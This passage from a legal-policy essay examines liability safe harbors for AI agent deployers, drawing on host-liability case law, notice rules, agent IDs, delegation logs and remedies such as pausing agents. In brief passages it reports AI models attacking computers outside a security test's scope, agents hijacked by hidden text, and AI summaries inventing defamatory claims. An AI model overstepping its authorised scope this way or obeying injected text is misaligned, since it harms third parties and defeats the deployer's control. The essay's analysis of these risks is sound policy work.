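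*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) combined two German cases. Frank Peterson, a music producer, had found recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman on YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had found its textbooks on Uploaded, a file-sharing service run by Cyando. YouTube sorted videos into categories and recommended them to viewers based on what they had watched before. Uploaded only stored files and gave uploaders links to them. The Court held that both could still be neutral, since a company can sort and recommend videos automatically without knowing that a particular one is illegal. It also held that using software to detect piracy does not make a host active. The German courts had to apply these rulings to the facts. A 2019 directive now imposes stricter copyright rules on large video platforms.

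In each case the host could process users' material extensively with software and keep its protection, but risked losing it by getting involved with a particular item, so automation was evidence of neutrality. This makes sense when the software sorts things that other people have made. An AI agent is also automated, but its software decides to place the order or write the message. The recitals of the Digital Services Act reflect this difference, at least for information, by denying the exemption to a provider for information that it supplies itself.

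### Russmedia

Even a conventional host may need more than neutrality to qualify for protection. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and a Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award on the ground that Russmedia was merely a host, and a higher court then asked the CJEU for guidance.

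The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, would have applied the usual test. The CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025) summarises his view that the marketplace could keep its exemption if its role was neutral and purely technical. He also thought the marketplace only processed the personal data in advertisements on behalf of others, so it did not have to check each advertisement before publication.

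In December 2025 the Court instead held that Russmedia was a controller of the data, meaning a party that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for that use under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Russmedia had neither written the advertisement nor known what was in it. But, as the law firm Reed Smith explains, the Court reasoned that the advertisement reached the public only because of the marketplace's design, and that Russmedia set the parameters of the publication. A marketplace must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear, and refuse them unless the advertiser is the person described, has that person's explicit consent, or can rely on another GDPR exception.

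Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to escape these duties. The E-Commerce Directive leaves data protection to other laws, so its exemption cannot interfere with the GDPR, according to eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*. The Court did not need to decide whether Russmedia had been neutral, because the exemption did not cover this type of claim however Russmedia behaved. Google and eBay, by contrast, risked losing protection because of what they did with particular advertisements or offers.

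Some lawyers say the ruling reshapes the obligations of online companies, while others doubt that it extends to different situations (Woods, 2025). The part about control is easy to apply to companies that deploy agents. If designing a noticeboard makes a company responsible for personal data in the notices, a company that decides which databases its agent can read and where that agent can publish will find it hard to avoid the same responsibility. Creating an EU safe harbor for agents would therefore require either amending the GDPR or leaving out privacy claims.

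### Google's AI summaries

Google often shows an "AI Overview" above its ordinary search results. Its AI model writes these few paragraphs from the pages it has found. Early in 2026 a German publishing house discovered that when someone typed its name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then presented this as true, describing the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed the typical tricks, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do.

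The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to the email address they had used, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

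On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, banned Google from repeating most of the statements. It held that they were Google's own because the overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, none of which connected the publisher with the dubious companies. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for the result. Because Google was more than a host of the overview, it could not rely on Article 6 of the Digital Services Act or on the notice-and-takedown rule that German courts apply to search engines.

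German courts had given search engines that rule because search engines cannot check the whole web and people could not use the web without them. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied, because Google could compare its summary with the pages it came from and people can find things from a list of links. Google argued that readers know to check what an AI tells them. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

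The judges considered requiring Google to check a summary only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because Google had received one. They rejected a duty limited to obvious violations, which is all German law requires of an ordinary search engine. The victim of a search result can still sue the website that made the claim, but no website had made this one, so under that limit a victim with a sound but not obvious complaint would have had nobody to sue.

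The decision is provisional. The court granted an interim injunction, and Article 6 does not stop a court from ordering even a protected host to end a violation. Nobody has yet had to pay damages under this reasoning. Google has said it will appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, it said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how the overviews work in general.

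Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin took a different view of the same product (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that an ordinary user would see the summaries as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. They also thought Google did not steer the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

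The two results can be reconciled. The Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used the perfume company's trademarks, not whether it was a protected host. The summaries in that case also reported comparisons that other websites had made, whereas the accusation in the Munich case was new. But the courts also disagreed about whether a company controls what its model writes. The Munich view is more convincing on that point, because Google chose the model and can change how it writes.

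In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the Munich position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin decision does not fit that pattern. Germany's highest civil court may settle the matter, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal.

### Four companies compared

The German cases concern words, but an agent's actions raise the same question of how much of the harmful act came from the company and how much from its customer. The answer varies with the company's business.

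| Company | What its customer supplies | What the company supplies | Resemblance to a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service running customers' agents | The agent, its instructions and its tools | Computers and storage | Close |
| Marketplace for other firms' agents | Finished agents | Listings, search and payment | Close for a plain listing |
| Developer selling access to a model | Instructions, tools and tasks | The model that chooses each step | Partial |
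| Company using its own agent on customers | A question or request | Everything else | Poor |

A cloud service is in nearly the same position as a web host. It can shut down a customer's agent, but under the YouTube ruling that power alone doesn't count as control, and it usually knows no more about what the agent is doing than a web host knows about the files on its servers. The main difference is that the agent acts from the cloud service's machines, so the claim may not arise from storage. A new law would have to cover running software as well as storing it. If the cloud service also supplies the model, it is in the developer's position too.

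A marketplace for agents resembles eBay in that it can list thousands of them and charge a commission without choosing what any of them does. It becomes less neutral if it promotes a particular agent or helps write its description. Under the Digital Services Act, a marketplace also loses its exemption from consumer-protection claims if it leads an average consumer to believe it is the seller. A company that sells other firms' agents under its own brand would run that risk.

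The developer is harder to classify. Like a host, it may have thousands of business customers and know little about what they are doing. But its model chooses each step, and if the model tends to mistake slow pages for failures, every deployer that uses it will have the same problem. No host has that kind of influence over its users' uploads. The Munich ruling doesn't settle the developer's position, because Google had both built the model and offered it to the public.

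A company that uses its own agent on customers has almost nothing in common with a host. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares that Canadian decision with the one from Hamm, where a cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely told visitors that its two well-known doctors were specialists in plastic surgery.

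The clinic did what a host must do under a safe harbor. It switched the chatbot off as soon as a consumer group complained, then added an instruction and a word filter to prevent the mistake. The court still ruled against the clinic, holding that the chatbot was its tool, not a third party. Quick removal helps a host keep its protection, but the court treated the clinic's quick, easy repair as proof that it had been in control all along.

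### When the user's instruction decides the act

The deployer of the chair-renting agent falls between these cases, because its agent works for a user who gave it a task. A supporter of safe harbors could argue that the user's instruction shapes what the agent does much as an upload shapes a web page. The Ninth Circuit gave this argument some support when it ruled for Perplexity, treating the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

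The argument works when the wrongful content is already in the user's instruction. If a man dictates a false review accusing the rental shop of theft and tells his agent to post it, the deployer has done little more than a host would. The shop owner can sue the man, and a complaint to the deployer can stop him from doing it again. If he asks for an honest review and the agent invents the theft, the accusation is new, as it was in Munich.

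American courts have drawn a similar line under Section 230. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences from menus. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site was not immune for the questions and menus it had written, but was immune for whatever users typed into an open comment box. (The site eventually won, because housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.)

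Most harm by agents will be less clear-cut. The man who typed "keep trying until it works" asked the agent to persist, but he didn't ask for thirty orders. People use agents so that they don't have to spell out every step, and the less they specify, the less their instruction resembles an upload. It would also be harder to prove who decided what. A hosted film shows what the user supplied, but the evidence of how an agent reached a decision is spread over the user's request, the deployer's standing instructions and the model's own steps. The deployer holds most of these records, so a safe harbor for acts that users specify would have to require the deployer to keep them and hand them over.

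### Immunity for companies that act

A legislature could also protect deployers without comparing them to hosts, because a safe harbor need not be limited to passive companies. Congress has shielded active companies before. Since 1986 it has protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits over injuries, and since 2005 it has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

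But in both examples the victim can seek compensation elsewhere. People injured by vaccines can claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and the victim of a shooting can at least sue the person who fired. If a deployer were immune for the thirty orders, the shop owner would have no fund to claim from and no wrongdoer to sue.

Supporters of immunity could reply that companies need it because they operate at such a large scale. Schneier estimates that Google's overviews produce 16,000 errors a second, assuming that 10% are wrong and that every search produces an overview. Even if the true figure is far lower, no staff could read every overview. Hosts persuaded Congress with the same argument in the 1990s. The Munich court's answer, that people can manage without AI summaries, is a weak guide for legislators, because Congress protected hosts partly to help new services grow.

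A deployer can often prevent many errors with one repair, whereas after YouTube takes down a pirated film, the next upload may be just as illegal. After the Hamm clinic added an instruction and a filter, its chatbot no longer made the mistake it had been making with any user. A limit on repeat orders would have protected every small shop that the chair-renting agent visited. Liability gives deployers an incentive to make such repairs before someone complains, and immunity until notice would weaken that incentive.

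These differences favour a narrower safe harbor, covering cloud services, plain marketplaces and deployers whose users specified the wrongful act. Deployers would then have a reason to make users specify more. For example, the agent could ask the man to approve each order before placing it, and he would probably have noticed by the third request. But if the deployer asks him to approve everything, he may click "yes" without reading, and the law would treat the orders as his choice even though he never really made one.

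## What a notice must say, and what the provider then knows

A host keeps its immunity only until it knows about a particular wrong, and it usually finds out from a notice. American and European law both set out what a notice must contain. Deployers with a similar safe harbor would rely on notices too, but someone harmed by an agent would find one much harder to write.

### The American notice

Under section 512(c)(3), a copyright owner's notice must contain substantially the following, according to the U.S. Copyright Office:

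- The signature of the owner or of someone authorized to act for the owner. Strangers with no rights in the work cannot use the procedure.
- The work that someone has copied, so that the host knows what the complaint is about. For several works on one site, a representative list will do.
- The material to remove, with enough information for the host to find it.
- The sender's contact details, which the host needs if it has questions or receives a counter-notice.
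- A statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. To make it honestly, the sender has to think about licences and exceptions such as fair use.
- A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner. The penalty deters people from posing as the owner.

The sender need not attach any proof. The host can open the video and see what the complaint is about.

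A notice only has to meet the requirements "substantially", so small errors, such as a misspelled name or an old area code, do not invalidate it. If a notice identifies the work, the material and the sender but lacks something else, the host must contact the sender promptly or otherwise help to complete it. The U.S. Copyright Office has found no case in which a host ultimately lost its immunity for failing to do so. A notice with more serious gaps does not count as evidence of the host's knowledge. The Ninth Circuit has refused to let a copyright owner combine several defective notices, sent over 14 months, into a valid one.

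Copyright owners and hosts disagree most about how precisely a notice must locate the material. Hosts want the exact web address of every file. SoundCloud told the Copyright Office that anything less makes removal extremely difficult, because its staff would have to find each copy and work out whether the owner had allowed it. The Copyright Alliance (2020), which represents copyright owners, answers that the statute requires only information "reasonably sufficient" to find the material. It cites an example from the statute's drafting history, in which a copyright owner complaining about an unauthorized "Internet jukebox" need not list every song on it.

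Courts have differed on how specifically a notice must identify infringing material. In 2001 the Fourth Circuit accepted a letter that named two newsgroups devoted to a company's photographs without listing each picture, while a New York court later rejected a notice that only listed musicians' names. The side that loses this argument has to pay to find the material, which on a large site can cost far more than writing the notice.

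### The European notice

Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can send a notice, whether or not the content harms them. The host's reporting form must let the sender provide four things:

- An explanation of why the content is illegal. The Act covers every kind of illegal content, so the host needs to know which kind to look for.
- The exact electronic location, such as a web address, and further details if the host needs them to identify the content.
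- The sender's name and email address. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave these out, which protects them from retaliation.
- A statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

A notice gives a European host knowledge only if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. An unsupported complaint that a restaurant review is false would probably fail this test. But in the eBay case, the Court of Justice said that national courts should take even an imprecise notice into account when deciding what the host knew. To keep its safe harbor, an American host must act on a complete notice even if it doubts the claim.

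Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organization a trusted flagger if it is expert in a particular kind of illegal content, independent of the platforms, and accurate in its work. All platforms except small ones must give a trusted flagger's notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, though they can still reject them. A trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices every year, and the regulator can withdraw its status if too many of its notices are poor.

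The United States has only private versions of this. In 2016 Donuts, a company that runs internet domain endings, agreed with the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade group, to investigate sites that the association reported for large-scale piracy.

Trusted flaggers could be even more useful for agents than for videos. A single shop owner sees only one weekend of strange behavior by an agent, but a trade association that collects complaints from fifty shops could recognize the same fault in all of them and explain it to the deployer.

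### Knowledge without a notice

A host can also lose its immunity without receiving a notice. It has actual knowledge if it knows that specific material infringes. It has red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person, whatever its own staff concluded. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that an upload labelled as part 3 of a full film, from someone with no connection to the studio, might be a red flag. Courts have been reluctant to find red flags. The Ninth Circuit held that even the web address "illegal.net" was not enough, since a site might call its photographs illegal to make them more enticing.

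The leading case is *Viacom v. YouTube*. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of what people watched on the site contained copyrighted material. In 2012 the Second Circuit held that this kind of general awareness did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor. Under the statute, a host must remove "the material" once it knows of the infringement, and it can do that only if it knows which items to remove. If general awareness were enough, YouTube would have had to search its whole site, which section 512 does not require.

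But YouTube's internal emails also named well-known shows, such as *South Park*, whose clips were on the site. The Second Circuit thought a jury might conclude from these emails that YouTube knew of particular clips, and sent the case back. It added that a host counts as knowing if it strongly suspects a specific infringement and deliberately avoids confirming it. The lower court ruled for YouTube again in 2013, because Viacom had not shown that YouTube knew about the particular clips in the lawsuit or had avoided learning about them.

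The Copyright Office thinks this reading makes red-flag knowledge almost redundant. At a public meeting in 2019, it repeatedly asked lawyers and companies for an example of a red flag that wasn't also actual knowledge, and nobody could give one. The Office thinks a red flag should trigger a limited duty to check further. The Second Circuit came closer to this view in a 2016 case against MP3tunes, a music-storage service. MP3tunes knew that the major record labels had sold no MP3s before 2007, so a jury could find that it knew earlier MP3s of their songs were pirated. The court described the resulting duty as "time-limited" and "targeted".

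The *Viacom* rule would work badly for agents. Suppose a deployer knows that its agent sometimes repeats orders on slow websites. Under the rule, the deployer would not count as knowing about the problem at the next shop until that shop's owner complained, so it would be immune each time. The rule makes sense for videos, because a host learns little about one upload from knowing about another, but a fault in an agent is the same wherever it appears.

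A safe harbor for deployers should therefore depend on whether the deployer knew of the fault. After a sound notice about the thirty orders, the deployer would have a reasonable time to fix the problem, and would then lose its immunity if the agent did the same thing to another shop. But a court might define the fault too broadly. Every deployer knows that agents make mistakes, and if that counted as knowledge, no deployer would have a safe harbor. So a notice should have to describe the circumstances closely enough for an engineer to look for the cause, for example that the agent orders again when a page takes more than ten seconds to load.

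### A notice about an agent

The owner of the chair-rental shop would need to tell the deployer most of what a copyright owner tells a host, plus several things a copyright owner can leave out.

| Item | What the shop owner could write | What she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her name, business and email address | Nothing |
| Agent | Any identifier in her website's records, or the customer's account name | Whether software placed the orders, and which version |
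| Deployer | The company named in the identifier | Who runs an agent that carries no identifier |
| Act | Thirty orders for twelve chairs each, with order numbers | What the user asked for |
| Time | When the first and last orders arrived, with the time zone | Whether the agent is doing the same elsewhere |
| Harm | All her chairs held for a weekend, and about $5,000 of lost trade | Nothing |
| Proof | Her website's records and the cancellation emails | The agent's instructions and steps |

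The person sending the notice should also state that she believes it is accurate, which would discourage false notices, and say what she wants the deployer to do. The time matters more than it does in a notice about a video, because the deployer may have to find one errand among millions in its records. The deployer can use the description of the harm to judge how urgent the problem is, especially if the harm is still going on.

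Proof is the hardest item because the shop owner can prove that the orders arrived, but only the deployer's records can show why the agent placed them. A notice should therefore oblige the deployer to preserve its records of the task, such as those the AI AGENT Act would require.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how precisely a victim must identify the agent. Requiring an exact identifier, as hosts require exact web addresses, would shut out most victims. Section 512's wording would work better, because a notice would be valid if it gave the deployer enough information to find the agent's task in its own records.

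### What a web address does

A web address identifies a single item, and the host can use it to view the item and find where to remove it. The victim can also usually tell from the site's name whom to write to. The thirty orders have nothing comparable. They are entries in the shop owner's own system, and deleting them would not stop the agent from placing more.

Her website will have recorded the internet address the orders came from, but that address may lead only to a cloud company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such addresses can change and that several people may share one. She may not even suspect that an agent was involved. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a website may be unable to tell them from the customer.

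Knowing the model would help with only part of the problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents built from the same release share the same model hash, a digital fingerprint, so the hash cannot distinguish one running copy from another. The deployer needs to find the particular copy if a stranger's hidden text hijacked it. But if every copy mishandles slow pages, stopping the one that ordered the chairs would achieve very little, and the deployer needs to know the version.

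### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier that covers both cases. One part would identify the system and the other the instance, which is roughly a single user's session with it. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up both that plane's history and information about its type. The identifier could also link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and any agents that created this one or that it created.

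In one example from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site has received the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and report it. The deployer gets several reports about the same ID, investigates, and shuts the agent down if necessary. Without the ID, a site could cancel the agent's access to its own service, but the agent could move on to others. Chan and colleagues concede that a deployer might ignore the reports. A safe harbor that depended on answering them would give the deployer a reason to respond. A public list of incidents for each system would also make it hard for a deployer to deny knowing of a fault.

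The ID has to be hard to fake. An attacker could alter a real ID on its way to a website, invent one and attribute it to a reputable deployer, or attach a real one to a different agent. Digital signatures can defend against much of this, but Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive, because a forged or stolen one could get an innocent user accused. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so they would also need an easy way to get one. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use online services.

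### Signed requests in 2026

The nearest thing in use is Web Bot Auth, a method of signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) describes how the agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on a web domain it controls. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The shop owner's records could then show that the orders came from an agent belonging to a particular domain.

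The internet company Cloudflare proposed the method in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted a draft on September 1, 2026, but has not finished the standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, and Google's agent signs some of its own. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing requests from Muse around October 12, though few carried a signature by the end of that month.

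The shop owner could answer only some of her questions from a signature. It must cover the website's name but need not cover the contents of an order form, so it might prove that the agent visited her shop without proving what it ordered. Amazon's service for running other companies' agents signs the agents' requests with its own key, so her complaint might reach Amazon instead of the deployer. (Amazon plans to offer separate keys for each customer.) If someone steals a key, the operator can take it off its list, but some websites will accept it until they refresh their copies of the list. An operator that does not want complaints can also leave its requests unsigned, much as Perplexity left out the label that would have identified its agent to Amazon.

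Websites can now also tell apart the users of a shared agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" lets a site act against one account behind an agent. The shop could use it to block the man who wanted chairs without blocking the agent's other users.

This precision threatens users' privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but worries that companies could use identifiers to link a person's activities across many services. An agent's search for a flight might reveal that its user has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without telling her employer.

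To complain, the shop owner needs only a code that the deployer can match to the man's account, not his name. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it when the law requires, as internet providers do now. American copyright law already lets a copyright owner who has sent a notice ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the person who posted the material.

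### An address for complaints

The victim also has to know where to send the notice. The Copyright Office runs a searchable public directory of hosts' registered contacts, and the Digital Services Act requires hosts to publish a contact point for their users. Neither rule applies to a company merely because it deploys agents.

Web Bot Auth could help fill this gap with little extra work. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public file in which an operator states who it is, what its agent is for and which keys it uses. A complaints address would fit in the same file, and the shop's software could use the signature to look it up.

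### When no single log shows the cause

Identifiers can help direct a complaint to the right company, but finding out what went wrong requires a log of the agent's actions. If several agents were involved, it may require several logs.

Suppose the man had used a party-planning agent from one company, which passed the chair rental to an ordering agent from another. The first company let its agent ask up to three times if it got no confirmation, and the second let its agent try each request up to ten times. The shop's page was slow, so the planning agent asked three times, the ordering agent used all ten tries on every request, and the shop received thirty orders.

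The planning company's log shows three requests, which is within its limit. The ordering company's log shows three apparently separate jobs with ten attempts each, also within its limit. The shop's log shows thirty valid orders. All three logs are accurate, but no one can find the cause without combining them and seeing that they concern one errand.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to connect such records. The user's software would record what the user asked for and approved, each agent would record its actions and what it passed on, and each outside service would record what it did. A shared identifier, passed along with the task, would link the records. Preferably, someone other than the agent's operator would store them, since an agent's log of its own behavior is weak proof to an outsider.

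This is still a proposal by two engineers, and the IETF has not adopted it. In July, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but Flanagan reports that one took place at its November meeting in San Francisco.

Better control over what agents may delegate would not have prevented the thirty orders. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), which covers agents that work across company boundaries, recommends that each agent in a chain be able to narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The ordering agent had authority to rent twelve chairs, and each order was for twelve chairs, but it wrongly used that authority thirty times.

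In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the law should require a record each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Without such records, a victim may be unable to show which company's agent caused the harm. A deployer may not even know which other agents worked on its behalf, because its own agent chose them during the task. The rule would be most useful if the records also carried a shared identifier, because otherwise the ordering company's three jobs would still look unrelated.

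In these chains of agents, the ordering company should keep its safe harbor only if it passes any notice it receives back to the company that gave its agent the job and tells the shop owner which company that was. Without this requirement, the shop owner's complaint would probably reach the ordering company, which could truthfully reply that its agent had kept within its limit. The planning company would not learn of the complaint and would keep its immunity, and its agent would go on asking three times.

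## Removing content and stopping an agent

A host that receives a notice must remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its safe harbor. Neither American nor European legislators have defined that word in hours. Delay matters more when the complaint is about an agent, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it.

### How fast is expeditious

The congressional committees that drafted the DMCA decided against a fixed deadline for removing content because facts and technology vary too much between cases. Courts have instead considered how much work a notice involves. In 2013, a federal court in New York found that Vimeo had acted expeditiously when it took three and a half weeks to act on a notice covering 170 videos.

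Live events leave less room for delay. A boxing promoter complained to the video site Ustream that users were showing a pay-per-view fight for free, and Ustream took about two days to act. By then the fight was over, and a recording is worth much less once people know who won. In 2015 a federal court in Delaware refused to rule without a trial that Ustream had acted fast enough.

The EU's Digital Services Act is no more precise, requiring hosts to handle notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". From 2017, however, Germany gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and generally a week for the rest, until the Digital Services Act displaced those rules. France passed a similar 24-hour rule, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020, partly because hosts with so little time would remove lawful posts.

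The shortest European deadline is for terrorist content, which a host must remove within one hour of an official order. The host can manage this because a national authority has already decided that the material is illegal. The authority must also explain the procedure at least 12 hours before it sends a host its first order. By contrast, a deployer with one hour to act on a shop owner's complaint would have to judge for itself whether the complaint was sound.

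### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The main American example of a fixed deadline is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, the requester's contact details, and a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith the image is nonconsensual. According to the National Law Review, the platform must act "as soon as possible", so 48 hours is the outer limit. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of.

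A host can ignore a copyright notice and risk a lawsuit, but it must comply with a valid request under this Act, even if no court would have held it liable for the image. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the deadline. Victims can't sue under this part of the Act, but enforcement doesn't depend on them. The FTC says it can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, so a platform that missed the deadline for 100 requests could face more than $5 million.

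Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, and the FTC opened a website that day where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026). The week before, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. In its advice to businesses, the FTC (2026) says it also wants platforms to let people track their requests, for example with a report number.

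Within days the agency warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its staff wrote that the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law, as the FTC template makes clear. In September the agency again asked victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. These steps show that the agency is serious about the Act, but they don't show how many platforms meet the 48-hour deadline.

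The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for material from users. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that probably includes messaging and gaming platforms, though it is unclear how broadly the agency will read "service". The Act would not cover most companies that deploy agents. If an agent posts a fake nude on a forum, the forum has 48 hours to remove the picture, but the Act doesn't require the deployer to stop the agent from posting it somewhere else. Similarly, the nudify companies must remove an image from their sites on request, but doing so doesn't shut down the software that made it.

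### Six ways to stop an agent

A host's main remedy is to remove the material or block access to it. A deployer has several remedies, which differ in how quickly they work and how many people they affect. The times below are rough estimates for a deployer that has already built the necessary controls.

| Step | Speed | What it stops | Whom it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Seconds | One errand | One user |
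| Revoke its credentials | Seconds to hours | Access that depends on them | Everyone whose agent shares them |
| Remove a tool | Minutes | One type of action, for all agents | Every user who needs the tool |
| Suspend the user | Minutes | That user's errands | One user, who may be innocent |
| Change the instructions for all copies | Hours, with testing | Some or most repeats of the fault | All users, usually slightly |
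| Ask the developer to fix the model | Weeks or longer | The cause, if the fix works | Possibly every deployer of the model |

Pausing the agent is the quickest step, but it can leave a job half done. In the chair-rental example, the agent cancelled the thirty orders on Sunday. If the deployer had paused it on Saturday and done nothing else, the orders would have stayed in the shop's system until someone noticed them. A deployer that pauses an agent therefore needs to check for unfinished work and cancel that work where possible.

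Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys or card authorizations an agent uses. This works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop, but it doesn't cancel an order a shop has already accepted. If thousands of agents share one key, cancelling it stops all of them. A deployer that gives each agent its own key can respond to one complaint without interrupting the other agents.

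Removing the payment tool would prevent every copy of the agent from placing further orders, but it would also make a shopping agent nearly useless. Changing the tool to refuse a second identical order without the user's approval would usually be better.

New instructions reach every copy of a model with little disruption to users, but the model may not follow them reliably. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI describes early experiments on how often its models attacked computers outside the scope of a security test. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its level in the simpler test setup when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial coding product. This is encouraging, but OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone would reduce the attacks.

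Only the developer can change the model itself. A retrained model may behave differently on unrelated tasks, so a careful deployer will test it before switching. The deployer of the chair-renting agent should pause the errand and cancel the orders within minutes, limit repeat orders for everyone the same day, and report the fault to the developer. A safe harbor should require the deployer to take the first two steps quickly, but it shouldn't make the deployer's immunity depend on how fast another company retrains a model.

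### Who is the repeat offender?

Section 512 also requires a host to adopt a policy on repeat infringers, tell its users about the policy, and reasonably implement it. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit denied Cox the safe harbor because it had a policy but had not reasonably implemented it.

BMG, a music company, sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who shared its songs. Under its thirteen-step policy, Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber, answered the next several with emailed warnings, and then began suspending the account. It considered closing the account permanently only after the thirteenth notice, and it reset the count to zero if a subscriber went six months without a notice.

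In practice Cox was even more lenient. Until 2012 it routinely reconnected the subscribers it had cut off and restarted their count, which one manager called an "unwritten semi-policy". It then stopped reconnecting them, but it also almost stopped cutting anyone off. BMG's monitoring company included demands for payment in its notices, and Cox automatically deleted all of them.

The Fourth Circuit held that Cox had no safe harbor because it had not implemented its repeat-infringer policy in any consistent or meaningful way. It also rejected Cox's argument that someone is a repeat infringer only if a court has found them liable. The court ordered a new trial on whether Cox was liable, because the jury had received a wrong instruction. *Cox v. Sony* has since left internet providers with much less reason to have such a policy.

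A small company can meet the standard without a written policy. Weeks after the BMG ruling, the Ninth Circuit accepted the unwritten policy of Motherless, a pornography site that one man ran largely alone. He had closed between 1,320 and 1,980 accounts for infringement. Both courts gave more weight to what the company did than to what it had written down.

A policy aimed at users works against a user who keeps telling his agent to post false reviews, but it works badly when the fault is in the agent. Suppose a deployer has 40,000 customers who each send the agent on one errand a week, and in one errand out of 10,000 the agent floods a shop with repeat orders. The agent would harm about four shops a week, or 208 a year. If the errors are random, the chance that a given customer is involved in two of them within a year is about 1 in 74,000. The deployer could expect to find a repeat offender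 among its customers only about once every two years, and by then the agent would have harmed more than 400 shops.

That customer may have done nothing wrong. In the MP3tunes case, the Second Circuit held that a person can be a repeat infringer without knowing that the copying is illegal. If Congress applied the same rule to agents, a customer could lose her account over a fault she could not have detected.

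In this example, the configuration (the combination of model, instructions and tools that all the customers share) is the equivalent of a repeat offender. A safe harbor should require deployers to count valid complaints by configuration and fault, and to withdraw or repair any configuration that keeps causing the same harm. If several deployers' agents show the same fault with the same model, the deployers should pass the complaints to the model's developer.

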